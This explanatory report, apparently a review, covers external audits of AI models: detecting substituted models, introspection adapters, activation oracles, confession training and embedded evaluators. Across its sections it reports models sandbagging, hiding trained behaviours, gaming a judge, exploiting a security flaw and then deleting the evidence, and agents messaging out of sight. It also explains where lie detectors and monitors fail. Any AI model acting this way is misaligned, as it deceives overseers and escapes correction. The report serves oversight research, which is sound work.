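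The success rates against LIME and SHAP do not transfer to language models, but the underlying weakness does, because language models also recognise many tests. The one-query audit does not transfer, because language models are not linear and there is no obvious measure of the smallest change to a text. Yadav and colleagues also assume an explanation method that both sides agreed on beforehand, whereas a self-explanation is just more text from the model. Their warning that answers may come from a different model applies to any system an auditor can reach only through an interface.

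### Is the auditor testing the right model?

Asking a model what it is does not reliably identify it. The open-weight models that Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* named their family and developer, but gave correct technical details, such as their size, less than 5% of the time. A system prompt, the instructions a provider adds to every conversation, could usually make them claim to be Meta's Llama.

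There is evidence that some resellers substitute other models for the ones they advertise. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services that sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, and found the services' addresses in the code of 187 research papers. They compared the replies of 24 models offered by three of these services with the typical replies of known models, and 11 failed the check. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of a set of medical questions correctly through Google's own service but about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues caution that such a check is evidence of a model's identity, not proof, and that a service that passes once may switch models later.

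Detection is difficult partly because honest providers also run the same model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test that allows for this:

1. The auditor collects one reply to each of 200 prompts.
2. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the advertised model to calculate how surprising each reply is, given the probabilities that the copy assigns to its words.
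3. The auditor fits one temperature to all the replies, which absorbs most changes that affect the whole batch.
4. The auditor counts the replies that are still far more surprising than expected and compares the count with those that honest settings produce.

Across 26 honest services, the test raised a false alarm in at most 6.9% of audits. When a provider diverted 10% of requests to another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the test never detected the substitution, even with 400 requests. *KBF* (2026) instead compares a suspect service with the developer's official one. In simulations, it detected 95% of cases in which the service diverted 15% of requests.

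These tests all need a trusted reference. *API-TAIL* requires the weights of the advertised model, while *KBF* and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* require a service that the auditor already trusts. If the developer itself is under suspicion and has not published the weights, the auditor has neither. Queries can then show that two services behave differently, but not that either one runs the model the developer described.

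Auditors may also get the same model as customers but with a different system prompt or filters. *API-TAIL* deliberately treats a provider's default system prompt as honest variation, so passing the test does not show that the model receives the same instructions for auditors and customers. An auditor can check by sending the same queries through ordinary customer accounts and comparing the replies, as long as the developer cannot tell whose accounts they are.

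A developer who recognises the auditor's queries can change the answers to mislead the auditor. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report about scam advertisements in Japan. Reuters reported that Meta monitored the search terms regulators used in its public library of advertisements, ran the same searches and deleted the scams it found. A developer may need to change very few answers. In an audit of 200 men and 200 women, a provider whose gap in approval rates between them exceeds the limit by one percentage point can hide this by changing two answers.

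Godinot and colleagues propose making the provider answer a much larger set of queries. Encryption lets the auditor retrieve the answers that count without revealing which they are, so the provider has to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing. The auditor can also include queries whose true answers are already known, for example from the public service. If the provider changes 2 of 400 answers and cannot recognise these checks, 50 of them have a 22% chance of exposing it. If it has to change 5% of its answers, the chance rises to 92%. The method as presented applies to yes-or-no decisions and needs a regulator who can impose it.

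### How access to the weights can mislead

An auditor who receives a model's weights still has to confirm that customers use the same model. A developer could hand over a cleaner version, and even a thorough analysis would describe the wrong model. De facto white-box access has the same problem, because the developer's machines run the analysis. With the weights, the auditor could at least apply a test like *API-TAIL* to the public service. But since that test missed a previous version of one model, it might also miss a slightly altered copy.

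Cai and colleagues see secure hardware as the most robust solution. Some chips can run a model in a protected area and certify which weights and software they loaded. The certificate could in principle also cover the system prompt and filters. In a small test with 64 simultaneous requests, running a model this way slowed text generation by less than 3%. The developer has to agree to use such chips, the auditor needs a way to identify the approved weights, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

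An auditor with access to the correct weights can still reach the wrong conclusion. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors in certain simple networks are undetectable even with full access to the network. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) found prompts that led both black-box and white-box methods to confident but wrong conclusions about two test models.

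Lie detectors that read a model's internal signals have also proved unreliable on models trained to deceive. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested three detectors that use activations or token probabilities. It measured balanced accuracy, which averages a detector's accuracy on lies and on honest answers, so guessing scores 50%. When the researchers instructed models to lie, the detectors' median scores were between 81% and 85%. On 13 model versions trained to hide a behaviour, the scores fell to between 50% and 65%. A detector that read the chain of thought scored 82%, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose reasoning revealed the lie.

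Cooney and colleagues also point out that a model trained to deny something may not be lying. It may have come to believe the denial or learned it as a reflex, in which case there is no lie to detect. Even if guilty models do lie, a detector that is right about 65% of lies and 65% of honest answers would, by finding nothing, lower an auditor's suspicion from 10% only to 5.6%. A single denial would lower it slightly more if 51% of guilty models confessed.

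## Can access to the weights make self-reports reliable?

Questioning a model about itself works badly partly because developers rarely train models to answer such questions truthfully. Someone with access to the weights can train the model to do so. They can also train a second model to describe the first one's activations, instead of relying on the first model's own answers.

### Introspection adapters

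Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to describe behaviours that they had learned from fine-tuning:

1. Take a base model, which was Llama 3.3 70B in most of the experiments.
2. Fine-tune hundreds of copies, each with a known behaviour. One copy plays down the risk of fire, for example, and another mentions tidal pools whatever the topic.
3. Write a first-person description of each copy's behaviour to serve as the correct answer.
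4. Train a single adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes each copy give its own description when asked a general question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics.
5. Attach the adapter to a new copy whose behaviour is unknown and ask it the same kind of question.

Because the questions are general, they do not reveal which behaviour a copy has. The adapter can give each copy the right description only by drawing on what fine-tuning changed in that copy. Its training minimises

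L(A) = −E[log p(y | x; M + Δᵢ + A)].

M stands for the base model's weights, Δᵢ for the change that gave copy i its behaviour, and A for the adapter, the only part being trained. The question is x and the correct description is y. The formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the copy with the adapter assigns to the correct description, then averages over copies and questions (the E). A probability of 5% gives a penalty of 3.0, and a probability of 50% gives 0.69.

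The researchers added another training stage to discourage the adapter from reporting invented behaviours. The adapter wrote reports on copies it had not seen, and another model scored the reports for accuracy. The researchers then trained the adapter to prefer the accurate reports.

On AuditBench, whose 56 models had learned to deny their hidden behaviours, the investigating agent succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter, 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The adapter described the hidden behaviour correctly at least once for 50 of the 56.

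An auditor would not know which descriptions were correct. Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent can submit ten guesses about each model, so the 59% does not reflect false alarms. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that these are common. When a model has none of the behaviours the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to report one of them anyway.

The adapter also worked in a case where searching the training data might fail. The researchers fine-tuned nine models to answer encrypted harmful requests, using data that was either harmless or encrypted. Another model reduced the adapter's answers to five guesses, which included the hidden behaviour 57.8% of the time. The adapter's answers described the models complying with harmful requests but never mentioned the encryption.

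The adapter had more trouble revealing underlying aims. The researchers asked a Llama version of the test model that exploits errors in reward models 100 general questions. With the adapter, the model admitted 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it. But it never stated that it was trying to please reward models, so an auditor would still have had no explanation for the behaviours.

The results on the two models that had sandbagged in the UK AI Security Institute's game were weaker. The adapter reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses from these models and 15.8% from comparison models that did not sandbag. If an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is sandbagging, one such report raises that chance only to about 19%. Shenoy and colleagues write that the adapter gave a signal where existing methods had found none. That claim is too strong, because training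 on a single correct solution had already exposed one of the two models during the game.

The adapter is harder to use on a finished product. It learns from copies that differ from a base model, so it may not report behaviour the base model already had. To test this, Shenoy and colleagues planted each of two behaviours in the base model before building the adapter. The adapter then reported them in 8% and 10% of responses, compared with 22% and 26% when they added the behaviours afterwards. Neither model had ever disclosed its behaviour when asked directly, so even 8% is an improvement. To get the higher rates, though, an auditor would need an earlier version of the model without the behaviour, and often only the developer has one.

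Models seem to need little help to describe themselves correctly. In Qwen3 14B, adding one fixed vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct reports. Shenoy and colleagues infer that models already contain the information in a form they can put into words, but do not claim that these reports are introspection in the strict sense.

### Changes that nobody planted

Developers who fine-tune a model for one purpose sometimes weaken its safeguards by accident. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether adapters can report such side effects. The researchers downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two open-weight models and tested each on 1,523 prompts from safety benchmarks. A judge scored how far each reply complied with the harmful request. The researchers then trained adapters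 to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither in categories such as fraud and cyberattacks.

They also designed a new adapter that processes the base model's contribution to each layer separately from that of fine-tuning. The table shows each method's accuracy on models and categories that were not in its training data.

| Method | Qwen3 14B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the fine-tuned model | 22.3% | 31.8% |
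| Guessing at random | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 48.4% | 51.0% |
| Probe | 45.0% | 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 47.0% | 43.6% |
| New adapter | 56.3% | 51.9% |

Simply asking the models did worse than guessing. The new adapter did best, averaging 41.3 against the standard adapter's 35.3 over a wider set of measures. But on Gemma it barely beat a method that always gives the same answer. On new categories for models already seen in training, a probe did slightly better than either adapter. Yoshida and colleagues conclude that the classification results alone do not show a clear practical advantage for adapters, but unlike a probe, an adapter can describe in words what has changed.

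An auditor with black-box access could give a model the same 1,523 prompts and measure the change directly. The adapter would mainly save effort when there are many fine-tuned versions to check.

### Turning activations into text

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made one from a copy of the model under study. To use it, an auditor runs the original model on a prompt and records its activations. The auditor then writes a question for the oracle with a placeholder for each activation, and the software adds the recorded activations at those positions:

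h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the recorded one, and the bars denote length. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. A recorded activation of (0, 2) is scaled to the same length, which gives (0, 5), and adding it to h gives (3, 9). This scaling lets the oracle handle recorded activations of any size.

The oracle learns from about a million questions with known answers, such as whether a film review is positive or which words came just before the recorded activations. Karvonen and colleagues applied it to the secret-keeping models from Cywiński and colleagues' study. The oracle found secret words 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method and about 7% for the best black-box method. When the secret was an encoded instruction, it scored 59, which was above the best earlier white-box method (52) but well below the best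 black-box method (about 97).

Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses wrongly and answers even when it has little evidence. The question can also suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their own oracles' scores by about 10%. When they asked one about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it gave a made-up reason about how memorable a brand name was.

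Natural language autoencoders avoid leading questions by not asking any. One model, the verbaliser, writes a description z of an activation h. Another, the reconstructor R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both start as copies of the audited model, and training minimises the average squared error:

L = E[|h − R(z)|²]

If the activation h is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.4, the description has removed 80% of that error, so it has recovered 80% of the variation. The versions for Claude models recovered 60% to 80%.

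This training rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked them in several other ways:

- They paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the descriptions probably do not rely on a hidden code.
- They edited descriptions and tested whether the model's behaviour changed to match. In the experiment with odd and even numbers, they made the steering vector by changing "reward" to "penalty" in a description and subtracting the original reconstruction from the new one.
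- They deleted individual claims. Removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average, but the difference was too noisy to identify which claims were false.
- They tested the tool on a model with a known secret, the Claude version of the model that exploits errors in reward models. AI auditors who could chat with the model and use the tool were able to find its aim without its training data, which the human team limited to queries had failed to do.

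That last result depended on which layer the tool read. A version trained on a later layer revealed some of the model's odd habits but nothing about reward models. An auditor who did not know the secret would have had no obvious way to choose the right layer.

These checks show that the descriptions contain real information, but not that any particular claim is true. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a monitor compared true descriptions of activations with false alternatives. When the alternatives described other activations, the monitor chose the true description in all 320 comparisons. When they were fluent versions of the true description with one to four claims falsified, it chose the true one only 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

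The training objective may be part of the problem. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that training made descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but added more unsupported details, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims. Chen proposes training the tool to model the range of activations that would fit a description, instead of just one, and reports that this slows the growth of unsupported details.

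Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried rewarding true claims and penalising false ones. This made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but they became vague when the researchers did this throughout training. The judge could reward only claims it could check against the text, so the improvement may not extend to claims about the model's intentions.

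Auditors most want such a tool to make claims about a model's intentions. Bazzani and Mossing mention an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that gained extra permissions by exploiting a security flaw and then removed the evidence. The tool described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. A transcript would show the removal but might not show the reason for it.

Their experiments also compare the tool with asking the model directly. They asked Qwen3 8B to identify writers' native languages from essays, then from descriptions of its own activations on those essays instead. It was usually more accurate with the descriptions, so its activations contained information that it did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the essays alone. For a question like this, an auditor could use a more capable model instead of examining activations.

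The tool was less helpful in explaining why a model had made a mistake. In another test, a judge used the tool's descriptions to decide whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. After the early stages, neither longer training nor a better design improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. An auditor with black-box access can find out by removing the hint and asking again.

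### Training a model to confess

In *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025), OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a confession after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed and assesses whether it did. A judge scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer. A model that cheats on a test therefore keeps any reward it got by cheating and is also rewarded for admitting it.

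In one example, a user asked for a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" after a sentence of 11 words, apparently to fool the judge. In its confession, it admitted that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI reports a false-negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. It defines a false negative as the model breaking an instruction and then not confessing, so the 4.4% is a share of all answers, not just of violations. If the model broke instructions in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess to about 9% of the violations. If it broke them in a fifth of its answers, that figure would be 22%.

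*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why training should favour honest confessions. Suppose a coding task is so hard that an honest attempt passes 10% of the time, while a trick fools the judge 50% of the time. Training on the task will favour the trick. If the model then denies the trick in its confession, the denial may also fool the judge half the time. But an honest confession can point to the line of code that carries out the trick, which makes the confession easy to verify, so it should earn the reward more often.

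OpenAI tested this argument with a judge that was bad at counting words. During training, the model's answers fooled the judge more often, while its confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all the violations.

The argument works best when there is something specific to admit. If a confession reports no problems, the judge has to check the whole answer again, which confessions were meant to avoid. A model that can tell what the judge will miss has less reason to be honest. Barak and colleagues also note that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and leave out problems nobody thought to ask about.

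In one of their sandbagging tests, the model learned that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After confession training, it appeared to confess less fully on this test than before. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it did so to stay below the threshold, so an auditor would not have learned its motive.

Confession training also changes the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an alternative that puts the honest reporter in an adapter that is switched off while the model works, so training the reporter cannot alter the behaviour the auditor wants to examine.

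### Training a model to explain its computations

For confessions, the judge uses the conversation to decide what counts as honest. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) instead took the correct answers from interpretability tools. They started with sparse autoencoder features of Llama 3.1 8B that already had short descriptions, such as "city names". They inserted each feature into a copy of the model as if it were a word and trained the copy to write the description. The loss has the same form as the one for introspection adapters. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 100, how well several models described features they had not seen in training.

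| Source of the description | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, the model under study | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative | 74.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, from another family | 70.3 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without this training | 40.1 |

Training made far more difference than whether the model was explaining itself. The predecessor did just as well as the model under study, which suggests that the advantage over Qwen comes from similarity to that model. When the explainers described whole activations instead of features, the gap was much wider, 49.7 to 21.1 on another measure.

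Self-explanation needed only 0.8% of the training data to match the method that copies the most similar feature's description. Li and colleagues therefore present it as a data-efficient complement to interpretability tools. It cannot be an independent check on those tools, because the model learns any mistakes in the descriptions it trains on.

The 76.2 and OpenAI's 4.4% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which method is more accurate. An auditor might ask whether a model broke its instructions, and a confession addresses that question. A description of a feature is useful only to an auditor who already knows which feature matters.

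### Who controls the reporting tool

All these methods require someone to train a model or read its activations:

| Method | Training beforehand | What the auditor needs when asking |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | An adapter, using hundreds of fine-tuned copies | The model with the adapter attached |
| Activation oracle | A copy of the model | The model's activations |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two copies of the model | The model's activations |
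| Confession training | The model itself | Queries only |
| Explanations of computations | A copy of the model | Internal features or activations |

An auditor who does this work needs to fine-tune the model and, for most of the methods, access its activations. De facto white-box access would be enough. But the self-reports then depend on deep access, so they cannot replace it.

Confession training also requires access to the weights, although an auditor can then request a confession with an ordinary message. The developer does the training and so chooses what the model learns to confess. An auditor who cannot examine that training has to trust the developer or test the results.

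A developer could bias a reporting tool using only true examples. When Shenoy and colleagues included models with harmless behaviours, such as a safety-conscious medical expert, in the training mixture, the average rate at which adapters reported misaligned behaviours on AuditBench fell from 40.5% to 25.6%. The researchers suspect that so many harmless examples taught the adapters not to expect harmful ones. An auditor who saw only the finished adapter would have no reason to think its training had biased it.

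### Testing the developer's tool on secret models

A denial is hard to interpret mainly because the auditor does not know how often a guilty model would confess. An auditor could measure this for a reporting tool that the developer builds and runs:

1. The developer finishes the tool and gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of its files, so that any later change can be detected.
2. The auditor secretly chooses some behaviours and fine-tunes copies of the model to have them. Other copies get harmless training.
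3. The auditor questions all the copies through the tool without revealing which are which.
4. The auditor calculates how often the tool finds a planted behaviour and how often it raises a false alarm, then uses the same tool on the real product.

Suppose the tool catches 90% of the guilty copies and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones. If an auditor initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the product is guilty, a clean report would lower that estimate to about 1.2%, and an alarm would raise it to 67%. A denial from a model given the strongest secrecy training in AuditBench would lower the estimate from 10% to only 9.9%. Measuring the tool's accuracy takes a fair number of test models. If it catches all of 20 guilty copies, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. It would have to catch all of 59 to lower that upper limit to 5%.

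The auditor would need to fine-tune the model but would not have to copy the weights or interpret any activations. Keeping the auditor's training data secret is harder, because the developer could read it if the fine-tuning runs on the developer's machines. A trusted third party or secure hardware could prevent this.

Testing on planted behaviours may also make the tool look better than it is. In Shenoy and colleagues' experiment, the adapter reported behaviours that were already in the base model less than half as often as behaviours added later. An auditor who tests the tool only on newly planted behaviours could greatly overestimate its chance of finding an aim the product had from the start. The auditor could plant some behaviours before the developer builds the tool, but the developer would then have to build another version for the test.

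A dishonest developer is the hardest case. A company that wanted to hide its model's loyalty to the company could build a tool that reports everything except that loyalty. The auditor could plant the same loyalty in some of the test copies, but only if it thought to test for it, and the tool might still behave differently when attached to the real product. Secret test models are therefore a workable way to check for faults that the developer does not know about and would want to find, but they offer much less protection against a developer who knows about a fault and wants to hide it.

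## What access do outside auditors get, and what stands in the way of more?

Auditors need a developer's permission to test its reporting tool on secretly fine-tuned models, to read activations, or to search training data. Developers mostly decide such requests themselves, in contracts that also set how long auditors have and what they may publish.

### Testing before release

In a Future of Life Institute survey of AI companies' safety practices (2025), OpenAI said it gave outside testers of its o3 model early checkpoints (copies saved during training) as well as the final candidates for launch. The testers included METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. By comparison, the investigators in the sandbagging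 game had 48 hours per model, more than the roughly 40 hours one person works in a week, and still misjudged most of the models.

For an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided:

- the final model and a "railfree" version, presumably one without some of its safeguards
- the model's original chain of thought, not a summary
- a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding software for the tests
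- updated answers to a questionnaire about risk

METR could therefore read the model's reasoning and see how it behaved with fewer restrictions, which ordinary customers cannot do. AISI tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release with its safeguards switched off. But OpenAI's list of the access it gave METR does not include activations or fine-tuning. METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team before publishing its post.

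Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint comes too late. A misaligned model may do damage inside the company long before release, and many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. The Hugging Face break-in happened during development, so according to Apollo Research, no test of a finished model could have caught it. METR investigated that incident in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. To discover this, an auditor would need records of what the agents did.

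### Evaluators inside the companies

After the details of the break-in became public, Anthropic promised to host "embedded" evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. A week later the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

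- Evaluators must be independent, with full editorial control, no other significant business with the companies and no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company should host several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. Companies may redact only to protect a few critical interests, and only for a limited time.
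- Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting their funding.
- Evaluators should have the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

In October, Anthropic began giving a team from METR employee-like access, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). According to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), the six team members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. The company cannot veto METR's reports but can require redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged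 material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Goodfire develops interpretability tools, and Transluce is a non-profit research lab. The table draws on the four organisations' announcements and on passages from OpenAI's announcement that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

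| Organisation | What it examines | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring records, some researchers | OpenAI must confirm what employees say before Apollo Research can publish it, unless it has other evidence |
| Goodfire | Problems that arise during training | Model internals | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
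| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Queries to checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | A handful of models with their original chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

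Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its six weeks of access are not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, or about 4,000 hours in total if all of them work full-time.

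Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objected that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but also concluded that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

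Internal messages can help an auditor a great deal in finding out whether the company ignored a warning, but less in finding out whether a model has a hidden aim. The training data that Apollo Research will see may be the most useful item in the table for finding a hidden aim, since every team that found the one in Marks and colleagues' auditing game had searched such data. Only Goodfire's description includes analysing a model's internals. OpenAI's programme therefore gives the other three organisations much more information about its models, but no clear permission to read activations or to fine-tune.

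### Access that readers cannot check

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) states a basic objection in its title. METR's review of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research shows that an auditor can see evidence it cannot publish. METR could state its overall conclusions about risk freely in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. The assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both METR's and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain about it.

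Readers of the report therefore have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that experts could interpret differently. NPR writes that the report still raised concerns about how close the leading companies are to having AI build more powerful AI without human help. But other researchers cannot repeat an analysis of documents they have not seen, though anyone with an account can repeat a query to a public model. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

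For this review, Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. Three weeks earlier, it had announced only a few categories of information that it could redact, so the announced terms may not apply to all of METR's assessments at Anthropic.

### How much access to ask for

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, each combining access to the model with information about it. They match these levels to three standards in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers should give evaluators "appropriate" access, a term the Code doesn't define.

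| Level | Access to the model | Information | Suggested use | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | Releases with much greater abilities | State of the art |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability, or when the decision to release depends on the results | More innovative processes |

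Access can also be graded by time, from no access before release to more than 20 working days. With more time and information, evaluators can correct false alarms by repeating a surprising test or finding out how the developer ran its own tests.

The levels are easy to communicate, but real arrangements often fall between them. In OpenAI's programme, Apollo Research will get far more information than AL1 includes, but its access to the models may be limited to queries and chains of thought. An auditor who reported only "AL1" or "AL2" would omit the most important distinction, between access to information and access to the models.

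In May 2026, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) asked for more than AL2 as the normal standard. Their main reason is that models increasingly recognise tests. They want outside evaluators to have, at a minimum:

- the original chain of thought
- permission to fine-tune the model
- versions with reduced safeguards
- the relevant tools and the activations

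If a developer can steer its model so that it no longer recognises a test, outside evaluators should be able to test the steered model too. More generally, outsiders should get access equivalent to what the developer relied on for its own assessment, unless the developer can show that they don't need it.

This parity rule has a practical advantage, because a developer that used activations to reach a reassuring conclusion can hardly claim that they are irrelevant to checking it. On its own, though, the rule would give developers a reason to avoid running tests, since outsiders could not demand a test that the company had never run. The proposed minimum would solve much of this problem.

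The evidence supports the requests for fine-tuning and steering better than the request for reading activations. Apollo Research and AVERI argue that training suppresses signs less easily in a model's activations than in its output, but activation-based lie detectors did poorly on models trained to hide something. Apollo Research conducts such evaluations, so it has a professional interest in wider access.

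### What the security objection covers

Developers worry about leaked knowledge as well as stolen weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and examine its safety filters also learns how to get round those filters, and an attacker could use that knowledge if it leaked. Evaluators who work for several companies may also unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. In one earlier leak, Meta's complete LLaMA model, including the weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent soon after Meta gave it to approved researchers in February 2023.

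*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) gives the most detailed account of these risks. It was written for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and draws on consultations with 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators, government and elsewhere. The study rates how much each type of access contributes to each type of harm. "High" means the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. The table shows some of these ratings, and a dash means the study gives none.

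| Access | Copying the model | Learning how the developer built it | Tampering with the model | Getting round safeguards | Accidental leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

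Hurel and colleagues stress that these ratings are only indicative, and some of the threats are theoretical. The ratings also describe the total risk of each type of access, not the risk that an auditor adds. Queries rate "High" for getting round safeguards, but every customer can already send queries, so an auditor who uses the same public service hardly changes that risk.

The row for reading internals covers both weights and activations. It has a "High" under copying mainly because someone could take the weights. A developer could avoid most of that danger by letting an auditor read only the activations from a few layers. Similarly, changing a model's internals is most dangerous if the altered model goes into use. An auditor who fine-tunes a separate copy in a closed environment cannot affect customers, and the developer can delete the copy afterwards.

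### Ways to give deep access safely

The security objection therefore depends on how the developer provides the access. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it permits | What could still leak |
|---|---|---|
| An interface that returns token probabilities or selected activations | Attacks guided by probabilities, probes | Details of the architecture, and outputs that could help train an imitation |
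| The auditor's code runs on the developer's machines | Every analysis except copying the weights, including gradients, steering and fine-tuning | Anything the code can send out |
| The auditor writes code on a mock model and the developer runs it on the real one | Any analysis planned in advance | The approved results, and the auditor's plans to the developer |
| A monitored room at the developer's offices | Reading documents and training data, interviews, and analysis on the developer's computers | Whatever the auditor remembers or notes down |
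| A copy of the weights | Everything | The model itself |

Running the auditor's code on the developer's machines gives the auditor de facto white-box access, and the developer can block theft of the weights by limiting how much data leaves. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes. If each set of activations from one layer contains 8,192 numbers, also at two bytes each, the 10,000 sets an auditor might use to train a probe take up 0.16 gigabytes. With a limit of one gigabyte a day, the auditor could export the probe's data within hours, but copying the weights would take 140 days. Training a sparse autoencoder on a billion sets would require about 16,000 gigabytes, or 45 years of exports, so the auditor would have to train it on the developer's machines and take away only the findings.

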